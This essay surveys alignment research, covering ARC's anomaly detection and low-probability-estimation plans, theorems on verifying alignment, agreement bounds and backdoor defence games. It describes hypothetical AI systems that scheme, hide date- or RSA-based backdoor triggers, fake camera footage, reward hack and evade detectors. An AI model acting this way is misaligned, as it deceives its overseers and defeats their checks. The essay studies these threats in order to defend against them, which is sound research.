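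In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC gave a much bolder answer. ARC now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern data from outside the system. For example, it once expected to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation. It now thinks it should be able to use a chess program's workings to calculate how much losing its queen lowers its win rate against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than it could by playing out games.

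The researcher proposed preferring the simplest facts about the outside world that account for the model's performance. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny share of the model's parameters. The claim that this particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search would look for something simpler to derive it from.

This answer is better than the one Matolcsi had, because it would now be clear if ARC failed. If ARC can't explain a network that plays chess against a fixed opponent, it can't attribute that failure to facts about the outside world. The researcher acknowledged that the change makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC hasn't yet tested the preference for simple facts, and doesn't plan to until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

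The researcher also limited the plan's scope. ARC doesn't promise that an AI built by an aligned AI will be aligned too. ARC would help automated researchers the same way it would help human ones, by providing good alignment techniques.

### Unusual reasons and bad reasons

An anomaly detector needs to tell bad reasons from reasons that are merely new. Matolcsi's second essay, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), describes a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm, shoots down the robber's and saves the diamond. The camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there, but it is there because of physics that none of the original examples involved. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would cover this case and exclude a faked video.

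Others at ARC agreed there would be some false alarms but expected them only in outlandish cases, while Matolcsi expected them whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He wasn't sure this was a meaningful disagreement, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

A broader definition would reduce false alarms but might miss real betrayals. For example, a schemer might always do whatever will bring it the most power in the long run, which means behaving well in training and eventually attacking. Its reason stays the same throughout, so a detector that looks for a change of reason might find none.

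To avoid defining an anomaly, ARC often studied an easier problem called safe distillation. Developers have a slow model, T, which they trust, and a fast model, U, which they don't. The detector must flag any case where U's answer differs from the one T would have given. It has to do this in about the time U takes, so it can't just run T. This problem is at least well defined, but Matolcsi didn't see how to use T to solve it. For example, U might be a strong chess network, and T a program that examines every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's neurons with the steps of an exhaustive search.

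ARC's proposal for the harder problem relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to be visible. To fool two cameras, an AI has to tamper with both. If we delete half the actions in its plan and predict what the cameras would then show, one may show the diamond and the other an empty room. Deleting half of an honest guard's actions may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. So the detector could search for a subset of the AI's actions that, carried out alone, would make the cameras disagree.

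A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, but Matolcsi thought an efficient search could probably deal with that. He was more worried about a robber who tampers with the cameras while an honest AI defends them. Deleting the AI's defence of one camera makes the cameras disagree, so the detector flags the honest AI for tampering. He says that ARC recognised this weakness and had no solution. The proposal might also fail if the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, since removing part of the action "hire them" doesn't produce a plan that leaves one camera untouched. Matolcsi supports similar experiments, such as adding noise to a model's internal activity to see whether it reveals deception. But they don't seem to need heuristic explanations, so even a success might do little to support the chain of reductions.

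Hilton listed false alarms among the objections that troubled him most, but reported that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could overcome all of them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one ARC researcher that doesn't represent the whole organisation, is less hopeful about anomaly detection. Its author writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold, and he lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan.

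The lack of a definition is a serious gap, because without one nobody can refute the claim that ELK reduces to anomaly detection. Matolcsi's nanobot example shows that a definition will be hard to find.

### Estimates lost in the noise

Low probability estimation is easier to define. Given a model, a distribution of inputs and a precise description of the catastrophe, the problem is to calculate the probability that the catastrophe occurs. In a talk called *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that repeatedly checks whether the year is 2032 yet. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, when it does something completely different.

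Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles and show them to the model, but a clever model might detect other details that don't fit, such as the wrong president. With low probability estimation, testers wouldn't need a convincing fake and could choose the president's name and other details at random, so that the articles convince the model only very occasionally. The estimator might identify three neurons that each check one detail, detect that the model would misbehave if all three fired together, and output a small but positive probability. Developers could then train the model to reduce that probability.

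This works only if the distribution makes the trigger likely enough. In his third essay, *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi recalls an example of Christiano's in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. People will eventually have enough computing power to factor it, and the AI can easily check that the factors are correct. But if testers show the AI random numbers of the right size, each has around a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being a factor. Even a perfect estimate of that chance would be too small to affect training.

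Hilton suggested in his talk that testers might describe a distribution without being able to produce examples from it. For a similar trigger based on a code that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, they could ask about "inputs whose code is a long string of zeros". They could also ask how the AI behaves given a correct factorisation. This would help only with triggers that testers have thought of, at least in general terms, and Matolcsi reports that ARC knew it would need more sophisticated methods for the worst case.

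Correlations in real data cause a different problem. In another of Matolcsi's examples, a model misbehaves if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In 10,000 prompts, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about once in 125 billion prompts. If they always occur together, they do so once in 5,000 prompts, which is 25 million times as often. The actual rate depends on the people who write the prompts, so studying the model won't reveal it.

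ARC argued that its estimates only needed to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, a good explanation should include that pattern. If it hasn't, it can't exploit the pattern. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable for guarding against a scheming AI, but it means giving up on predicting accidents, since a model may not have learned how often something will trigger one.

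He also never understood what "the model's knowledge" meant. On the clearest reading, it includes the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own trigger occurring. But getting a model to reveal a belief it would otherwise hide is the ELK problem. On that reading the chain is circular, because ELK reduces to low probability estimation, which requires solving ELK.

The early experiments were discouraging too. Hilton and his colleagues used language models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. They defined a "catastrophe" as the model predicting a randomly chosen word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word. They chose words for which the probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method about as much computing power as 100,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models a billion times.

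Their best method that looked inside the model split its final internal state on each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. It assumed that the two parts are independent, so a thousand runs gave a million combinations. This did much better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which uses inputs that make the event more common and then corrects for that choice. If the chosen inputs all occur a thousand times as often in the test as in normal use, one divides the observed rate by a thousand. So black-box methods, which don't rely on a model's internal structure and which ARC thought would fail in the worst case, did better on the cases it could measure. Matolcsi called this a negative result, and Hilton also said that black-box methods were "kind of in the lead". ARC went back to simpler networks and more theory.

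### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the resulting new goal. ARC would try to estimate a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as it could by running the network on random inputs for the same length of time. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average output is the probability of a catastrophe.

ARC's example shows how much structure could help. A catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who only watched for catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ runs to expect to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million runs, or 3 × 10⁶ in all, and multiply the results. The estimate would be rough, because each condition would occur only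 about once. But 100 million runs per condition would be enough to estimate each probability to within about 10%, and that is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An estimator therefore needs a reliable account of how the parts of the network are related, which the explanation is supposed to provide.

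The matching sampling principle conjectures that for every kind of network there is an estimator, and for every network of that kind a short explanation, such that the estimator does as well as sampling. Let 1/ε² be the number of runs that sampling would use. The estimator may take about as long as those runs. For a randomly chosen question c about the network, let μ be the true average answer, σ² the variance of the answers over random inputs, and G the estimate. The principle requires that, on average over c:

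(G − μ)² ≤ ε²σ²

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling. ARC added the random questions because its first version had only one question, so the "explanation" could simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC can't yet define. Roughly, its estimates must never rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Take a network with 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, and an explanation that gives no reason to expect any output but 0. If the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that are checked, someone who relies on sampling will conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator must give about 0.0001, which counts the 100 known ones and treats every other output as 0. This is a poor estimate if the network always outputs 1, but ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation for this, which the estimator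 could use. The rule is strict because a deceptive AI can behave well on every input that people check.

ARC gives an example of how such a handicapped method could keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. A gap that large across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs can't be an accident, so some structure must cause it. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits don't matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

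Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough to solve low probability estimation. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance and developers can run the model only 10,000 times, the typical error of sampling is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. An estimator that always answered zero would be wrong by only 10⁻⁹, so it would meet the accuracy requirement but never warn of a catastrophe. ARC expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks. The example of the three conditions shows that this is plausible, but it is a further step in the reduction, and ARC hasn't proved it.

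It must also be possible to find the explanation. In a version of the principle that ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm monitors the network's training and builds the explanation in about the same amount of time, which would roughly double the computation needed for training. ARC has thus said how much computation the aligned system would need, which is one of the things an explicit conditional should state.

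### A public test of the easiest case

Anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling on a given network. ARC's first successes were with random networks, which have learned nothing and so need no explanation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that significantly outperform sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. The method calculates the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of the numbers in each layer from the same statistics for the previous layer, without running the network on any input. ARC also used the method to demonstrate low probability estimation and training a network against such estimates.

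Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, and ARC says that matching the performance of sampling on one with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". ARC's plan is ultimately meant for networks with perhaps a trillion parameters.

In 2026, ARC and the contest company AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate their average outputs within a fixed computing budget. ARC's own methods broke down as networks got deeper, and it hoped others would improve them. It allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

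The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers, each 256 neurons wide. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give methods like ARC's a better chance. They set an entry deadline of 17 October 2026, and a participant wrote that the organisers would announce the winners on 15 November.

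jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a participant who used a language model to digest the entries, describes one team that built both kinds of estimator. Its mechanistic method cut the error by 77% compared with a version of ARC's approach. But the error was still 7.94 times that of a method that ran the networks on a carefully spaced set of inputs. An earlier version of the survey warns that the published methods are a heavily selected sample. One participant found that 864 of 1,405 graded entries had scored better than his own, and that nearly all of them were undocumented.

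Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's expectation, at least for networks of that shape and the methods people have found so far. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, under which a good estimator exists but may be slower than sampling by a constant factor. Cryptographers have a similar difficulty with theorems that hold only as keys grow without limit. A win for mechanistic methods in Phase 2 would support ARC less than a win in Phase 1 would have, because the organisers redesigned the networks to favour those methods.

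Still, Matolcsi and his colleagues could not have run such a test in 2024, when nobody could say what would count as a good enough explanation. ARC made this step testable by replacing "explain the model" with a number that people can compare with the result of sampling.

### What the new plan still needs

ARC's 2026 overview describes a plan in which developers record each piece of structure as training adds it to a model. They give this record as advice to an estimator, which calculates the chance of a catastrophe on a suitable distribution of inputs. Then they train the model until that chance is acceptably small.

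The advice is one of the least developed parts. ARC thinks it may be a compressed description of how the network came about. For example, the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are enough in principle to specify AlphaZero, a program that learned those games by playing against itself. But reconstructing AlphaZero from that description would take a long time, so the advice might also include longer programs that run faster. The overview's author admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and says continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

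Cryptographers study a way of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation. If it could hide a finished network's workings, studying the weights would be hopeless in the worst case. Developers may therefore have to watch training, and ARC proposes noting each structure as training creates it. The reduction then also assumes that somebody recorded the training, so it wouldn't cover a finished model whose developer kept no such record.

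ARC has also spent little time on real data, although it now has specific technical questions to work on. Its simplest idea is to use samples to learn about the inputs, then calculate what the model does with them. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average, and a model fails on any input more than three standard deviations above the true average. The true failure rate is 0.135%. With 100 samples, counting failures gives a typical error of about 0.37 percentage points. Using the same samples to estimate the average, then calculating the failure rate from the curve, gives a typical error of about 0.04 points.

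The improvement depends on knowing the shape of the curve. In the language-model experiments, Hilton and his colleagues fitted bell curves to the models' internal states, but the curves described the rare extremes badly. Matolcsi's unkind prompts pose a similar problem, since one can learn little from the common prompts about how the rare properties combine. ARC's approach to real data is therefore more concrete than it was, but Matolcsi's objection still applies.

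According to the overview, the most neglected question is what to align the model to. The plan requires a mathematically well-defined function, however slow, that scores a model's outputs or the states of the world they lead to. ARC suggests building a catastrophe detector from existing AI models that investigate each output at length, but acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. One hope is that the advice will contain every fact the model has learned. If the model discovered that some chemical improves refrigerators and destroys the ozone layer, the estimator would have that fact too and could use it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

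A good outcome still has to be defined in a way that distinguishes a safe diamond from a convincing video of one. The overview expresses hope that anomaly detection could help with this if it worked. While that work is on hold, the robustness half of the 2024 chain has a conjecture and a public benchmark, and the ELK half has neither.

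## Which reductions about alignment have been proved?

Some steps in ARC's plan are still undefined, but researchers have proved theorems about other parts of alignment. Some of these are encouraging, such as those about debate. Many of the others are reductions in the opposite direction from the ones people usually claim. They show that a problem known or believed to be hard reduces to an alignment task, so the task is at least as hard.

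Such a theorem can show that a particular core problem is a bad choice because nobody could solve it as stated, but it can't show that solving one part of alignment is enough to solve the rest.

### Checking every possible model

The simplest of these theorems starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No program can decide this in every case. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

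*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reduces the halting problem to checking whether a model is aligned. The paper assumes that developers have a perfect judge, a function that takes an input and a model's output and decides whether the output is acceptable. The judge must accept some outputs and reject others. The task is to decide, for any model, whether the judge would accept its output on every input.

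Suppose a verifier could determine, for every model, whether it always answers acceptably. To find out whether a program P stops, we write a model that responds to any question by first running P, then giving an acceptable answer once P has finished. This model always answers acceptably if P stops, but it never answers, and so fails, if P runs forever. We could therefore find out whether P stops by giving the model's code to the verifier, without running the model. No program can determine this for every P, so no such verifier exists.

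This argument counts a model that never answers as a failure. If silence counts as safe, the proof still works with a small change. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tries to solve a puzzle and, if it succeeds, opens a safe it is forbidden to open. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. For example, the puzzle could be to find an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Certifying that program would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do since 1742.

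Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are restating established theorems in terms of AI. They credit *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) with a similar argument about deciding whether an AI would cause harm and whether people could contain it.

### One model instead of all of them

The theorem is about finding one procedure that is right about every program anyone could write, whereas a company usually wants to know whether the one model it is about to release is safe. Melo and colleagues stress that the key word is "arbitrary". For a single model, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. We may not know which, but the theorem doesn't rule out finding a proof.

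Developers could also start with components that provably satisfy the judge and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. Every model they built this way would be acceptable, even though no verifier could correctly classify every possible model.

Another option is to build only models that are certain to stop. A feed-forward network, which passes each input through a fixed number of layers, does a fixed amount of computation, so a verifier could try every input. But this could take far too long. There are about 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a 12-character message, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

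Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge on each output instead, and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless one. This works for any model that always stops, though it takes extra computation and may make the model less useful. The guarantee no longer holds if the model runs in a loop that may never end, as in an agent that keeps calling a language model until a task is finished. Limiting the number of steps would restore the guarantee. The filter also needs the perfect judge that Melo and colleagues assumed at the start, and finding one is much of the informal problem.

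More recent theorems show that checking can be hard even for small networks that always stop. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for networks with three neurons in each layer, deciding whether any input makes the output zero is NP-complete. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) has a similar result for networks four neurons wide. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports a broader 2026 theorem by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) finds that checking the safety of a fixed finite system is decidable but PSPACE-hard in the worst case.

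These theorems are closer to practice because real systems are finite, but they still concern the worst case. The networks constructed in the proof by reduction encode difficult formulas, and nobody has shown that training on ordinary data produces networks that are equally hard to check.

Pérez-Acle investigates how much the difference matters when an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper reads the code and decides which may run. The gatekeeper may approve a program only with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program opens the safe, watching it run will eventually prove this, but no system of evidence can clear every program that never opens it. Two other rules require that a program's published output not depend on a secret and that the program eventually answer every request. For each of these rules, neither obedience nor violation can always be confirmed.

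A time limit makes all three rules checkable, since the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some program. He also proves that any n-bit rulebook that never approves a bad program must leave out some good program of about n bits. A longer rulebook therefore helps, but it will still miss some good programs.

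In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the obstacle came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. These include programs that obtain the gatekeeper's verdict on themselves and then do the opposite. This is less of a problem for a company releasing a model that isn't trying to defeat its tests than for a gatekeeper checking code written by a scheming AI. Even that gatekeeper can reject any program it can't confirm is safe. It would lose some useful programs, but the theorem doesn't show that it would have to let a dangerous one through.

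### Agreeing about many objectives

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, first released in 2025, Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree about what is good.

There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is actual, and each has some private information. They exchange messages and update their beliefs. They have agreed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

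Nayebi proves that there are objectives and starting beliefs for which every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

The formula alone doesn't show that the number of bits required is prohibitive. Ignoring constants, it gives about 1,700 bits for five agents, ten objectives and ε = 0.01, and about 20 megabytes if there are a million objectives instead. The number becomes prohibitive only if there are astronomically many objectives. This would happen, for example, if every state of the world needed its own objective, since a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

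The number of objectives in human values, M, depends on how we model those values, and the theorem doesn't determine it. We could treat the overall goodness of an outcome as a single objective, which makes M equal to 1, or we could separate privacy from honesty and divide each into thousands of cases.

A stronger bound, for agents that update gradually and first settle on shared starting beliefs in a particular way, also grows with the number of states. With 10³⁰ states and substantial initial disagreement, the bound would be too large to be practical even for one objective. Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power that learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents differ only about a possibility that both think is extremely unlikely, they may need a huge number of samples to discover the difference. If their probabilities differ by one in a trillion, they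 would need on the order of a trillion samples.

He infers from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. That goes beyond the sampling theorem, which covers only agents that treat one another as black boxes. ARC is trying to avoid the same limit by calculating rare behaviour from a network's structure.

For two agents with limited computing power and a single objective, he calculates that his method might take a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits, even with loose standards of agreement. This number comes from an upper bound on one algorithm, not a lower bound, so a better algorithm might be much faster.

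Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible in his model. With unlimited computing power, the number of messages needed grows in proportion to the number of states and, at worst, to the cube of the number of objectives. Alignment therefore becomes more feasible when people choose a small set of objectives, restrict the range of situations, or find structure in the task that makes most states irrelevant. The agents must also be able to evaluate outcomes and model one another's beliefs, and the noise in their messages must be well behaved. For large systems, he recommends checking the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous instead of trying to cover every situation.

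He defends studying ideal agents by arguing that if alignment is hard for them, it can only be harder for real ones. But his objectives are a worst case, since he constructs them to make agreement hard to reach. Real people's values may overlap so much that agreement on a few of them settles most of the others.

Agreement also differs from alignment. An AI could estimate human values perfectly and not care about them. An AI that always lets people stop and correct it might be safe while disagreeing with them about a great deal. Nayebi's definition also requires AI systems to agree with one another, which people may not need. His bounds are therefore most informative about plans in which AI systems must learn many separate values from many people, and much less informative about plans that require only a narrow kind of obedience. He seems to accept this last point, because he suggests looking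 for small sets of values that would be enough for safety.

### Detecting a hidden trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied backdoors at ARC as an analogy for deceptive alignment. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class of functions. Each function answers 0 or 1.
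2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class, f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The class is defendable if some defender wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

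If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of losing depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 above a certain temperature" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule answers 1 at 10 degrees and 0 at 20. The defender's chance of losing is roughly the VC dimension times ε, up to a constant, and never has to exceed one half. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and backdoors that affect one input in a million, the chance is around one in a thousand.

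Real defenders have limited computing power, but Christiano and colleagues prove that they can still defend any efficiently learnable class of functions if the backdoor is rare enough. A class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can work out any function in it, almost exactly, from random examples. The defender learns what a normal function would answer on the suspicious input and compares this with the actual answer. This is a positive reduction from defence, the original problem, to learning, the core problem.

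The corresponding negative result covers circuits of reasonable (polynomial) size, which include practically any fast computation. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing at random, even when the backdoor changes the answer on only one input. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, so the difficulty comes entirely from limited computation. Cryptographers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

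Defenses can also work without learning. Decision trees reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and Christiano and colleagues found that a defender can protect trees of reasonable size, on uniformly random inputs, by counting the questions. A backdoor that affects an extremely small share of inputs can be reached only through a long series of questions. Random inputs rarely lead to such a series. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most about one in a thousand leads to 20 or more questions, so the defender can treat a long series as suspicious. Counting the questions takes no longer than using the tree once.

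"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" conjectures that if one-way functions exist, some class of functions is fast to compute and efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The paper proves one version of this for programs that can consult a random function, and another without the random function, in which the functions in the class may be too slow to compute. The conjecture itself still appears to be open. The paper also asks for a natural example of such a class and suggests looking at circuits with few layers. An example would matter for alignment because it might reveal more defences that, like the one for decision trees, examine how a model reaches its answer.

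When the game is applied to deceptive alignment, f represents a cooperative model, f* a deceptive one, and the trigger a situation in which the deceptive model misbehaves. Christiano and colleagues point out that the deception would arise from the training process and the model's architecture, rather than from a trigger that someone planted at random. A defence that works by learning may therefore fail, because a similar learning process produced the deception.

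The negative result doesn't carry over directly either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of cryptographic scrambling the proof relies on, although a trained model may be hard to read in a looser sense. Developers can also examine the whole training process, which the defender in the game can't. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It argues that if an attacker could install a hard-to-learn trigger using only training data made from examples of it, training on that data would itself be a fast way to learn the trigger. The paper's main theorem therefore covers only efficiently learnable triggers.

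Other researchers have formalised the problem differently, and this changes how hard it is. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), the attacker can choose particular inputs, which makes defence harder, but has less control in other respects. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), the defender recovers good answers from a suspicious model instead of detecting the trigger. This is worthwhile only if it takes less work than learning a clean model from scratch, and the paper shows that in general it can't unless the distribution of inputs is restricted. A theorem about one of these games need not hold in another, and none of them is exactly the problem of detecting a deceptive AI.

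### What a proof can settle

A proof removes doubt about whether a conclusion follows from its formal assumptions. Suppose we are 70% confident that an informal argument is valid and 60% confident that the problem it describes is the one we care about. If these are independent, we should be 42% confident that the argument applies. Proving the argument raises this to 60%, and checking the proof further cannot raise it above that.

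The remaining doubt is about the translation, and readers can easily miss it because titles tend to describe the informal problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* sounds like a claim that no prison could work, but the argument that Melo and colleagues attribute to it concerns a general procedure for deciding whether containment works, and a prison can hold without such a procedure. Melo and colleagues published their own work in 2025 under the title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, although they had warned in the 2024 version that being able to decide whether a model is aligned doesn't make it aligned.

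A formal statement makes the translation easier to criticise, just as Wentworth's stated assumptions made his claim easier to dispute. It also helps researchers identify which condition to change. For example, if a defender fails because it has access only to the finished model, they can study what happens when it also has access to the training.

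## Why do so few informal reduction claims get checked?

Stating a claim precisely makes it easier to criticise, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. Claims that solving one part of alignment would solve another usually appear in a blog post or a few lines of a research proposal. We should find out whether these claims do go unexamined before trying to explain why.

### How many research agendas have a critic?

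Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts recent work into research agendas, with about 800 links, and lists published critiques of each agenda where Arb found any. By our count, it covers 74 agendas, excluding the entries on companies. Of these, 45 have at least one critique of their own listed, six share a set of general critiques, and 23 have none listed.

| Area | Agendas | With a critique of their own |
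|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of models | 12 | 12 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 3 |
| Model psychology | 5 | 4 |
| Better training data | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 |
| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 3 |
| Theory, including work on correctable AI and on AI concepts | 9 | 5 |
| Goal robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Other methods that treat the model as a black box | 10 | 3, and 6 share general critiques |
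| Alignment with many agents or institutions | 6 | 0 |

So most agendas have at least one critic, but a critique of an agenda needn't examine a reduction claim. All 12 agendas on evaluations have critics, who mostly ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, for instance when a model can tell it is being tested. For debate, the only critique listed dates from 2022, three years before the safety case sketch and the prover-estimator protocol. For Scientist AI, a plan to build powerful AI that predicts and explains but doesn't act, Arb describes critiques as "hard to find" and points to a forum comment.

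Some of the agendas without a listed critic make claims that closely resemble reductions. One proposes to align AI with the role of a good participant in human practices and institutions, instead of with goals or rules written down separately. According to Arb's summary, many classical alignment problems come from a single mistake about what human values are, and correcting it "will unblock" four of them, including the fragility of human values and the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as power. About five people work on this agenda, and Arb lists no critique of it. Another agenda, mild optimisation, aims to build AI that settles for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. Arb's summary includes the "moonshot" hope that this is the recipe for fully aligned AI, and again lists no critique.

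By contrast, Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which supplies one of the assumptions in his reduction to interpretability, has four. Wentworth stated his assumptions and Armstrong didn't, but one case is too little to show that clear claims attract critics. Wentworth is also much better known than most people on the list.

The count has other weaknesses. Arb's researchers say they aren't specialists in most of these agendas and spent only about two hours on each. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, they looked for critiques through links between forum posts, Google Scholar citations and manual searches, and mostly left out criticism on social networks. The page describes technical critiques as "somewhat rare" but notes that the list probably misses a great many. The 23 include AI control, which tries to get useful work out of AI systems that may be working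 against their overseers, even though control has well-known critics, including Wentworth. So 23 is probably too high.

Small agendas are only somewhat less likely than larger ones to have a listed critique. Arb estimates how many people work on most agendas. Of the 18 with an upper estimate of ten or fewer, nine (50%) have a listed critique, compared with 32 of the 45 larger ones (71%). Without the evaluations, the shares are 47% and 62%.

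Only a handful of people criticise theoretical work, which is where most of the reductions we have examined belong. Five of the nine theoretical agendas have a critique listed. For two of the five, ARC's heuristic explanations and an unrelated mathematical theory of agents, the only critic listed is David Matolcsi. For another, which includes UK AISI's work on debate, the critique is the team's own. Without Matolcsi's critiques and the team's self-critique, only two of the nine agendas would have one listed.

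### Comments as a form of review

Someone could object that this way of counting misses how the field reviews its work. Alignment researchers publish much of it on forums, where anyone can reply the same day and the replies are public. In the comments, readers asked Armstrong what would count as solving value extrapolation, tested Hubinger's diagram against the case of a well-meaning researcher who builds a dangerous AI, and attacked Wentworth's assumptions. Jacob Hilton of ARC conceded an important point to Matolcsi in a comment thread. Few journal referees get such a concession from an author, and their reports are usually private.

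Arb's review is a good example. Arb asked ten friends to review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. The published version still contained an entry on the company AE Studio that listed three papers under titles that didn't exist, and a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that didn't exist at all. Anyone who clicked the link to the critique would have noticed that it was a placeholder. A commenter reported all this and supplied the correct titles. Arb corrected the titles and left a blank where the critique was.

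A commenter caught the fault that the invited reviewers missed. The commenter described the papers as "our actual outputs", so they were from AE Studio and were checking an entry about their own work. They added that they didn't know how many other entries had the same fault. Readers with no connection to an entry had little reason to click on its links. Most reduction claims don't misdescribe anybody's work, so nobody has the kind of reason to check them that this commenter had.

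Comment threads also have no procedure for reaching a verdict. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote a long reply to Matolcsi explaining how the plan had changed. Matolcsi, who was in a new job, thanked them and said he was no longer "in the loop enough to constructively engage". This was reasonable, but it meant that the person who had criticised the old plan in most detail did not assess the new one.

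### Plans that nobody has written down

Readers can't check an argument they have never seen. Soon after Matolcsi joined ARC, he noticed that many of the key questions its researchers were working on had not been written up, so the public and potential job applicants knew little about them. He volunteered to write them up, with ARC's support, and started the first drafts more than a year before he published.

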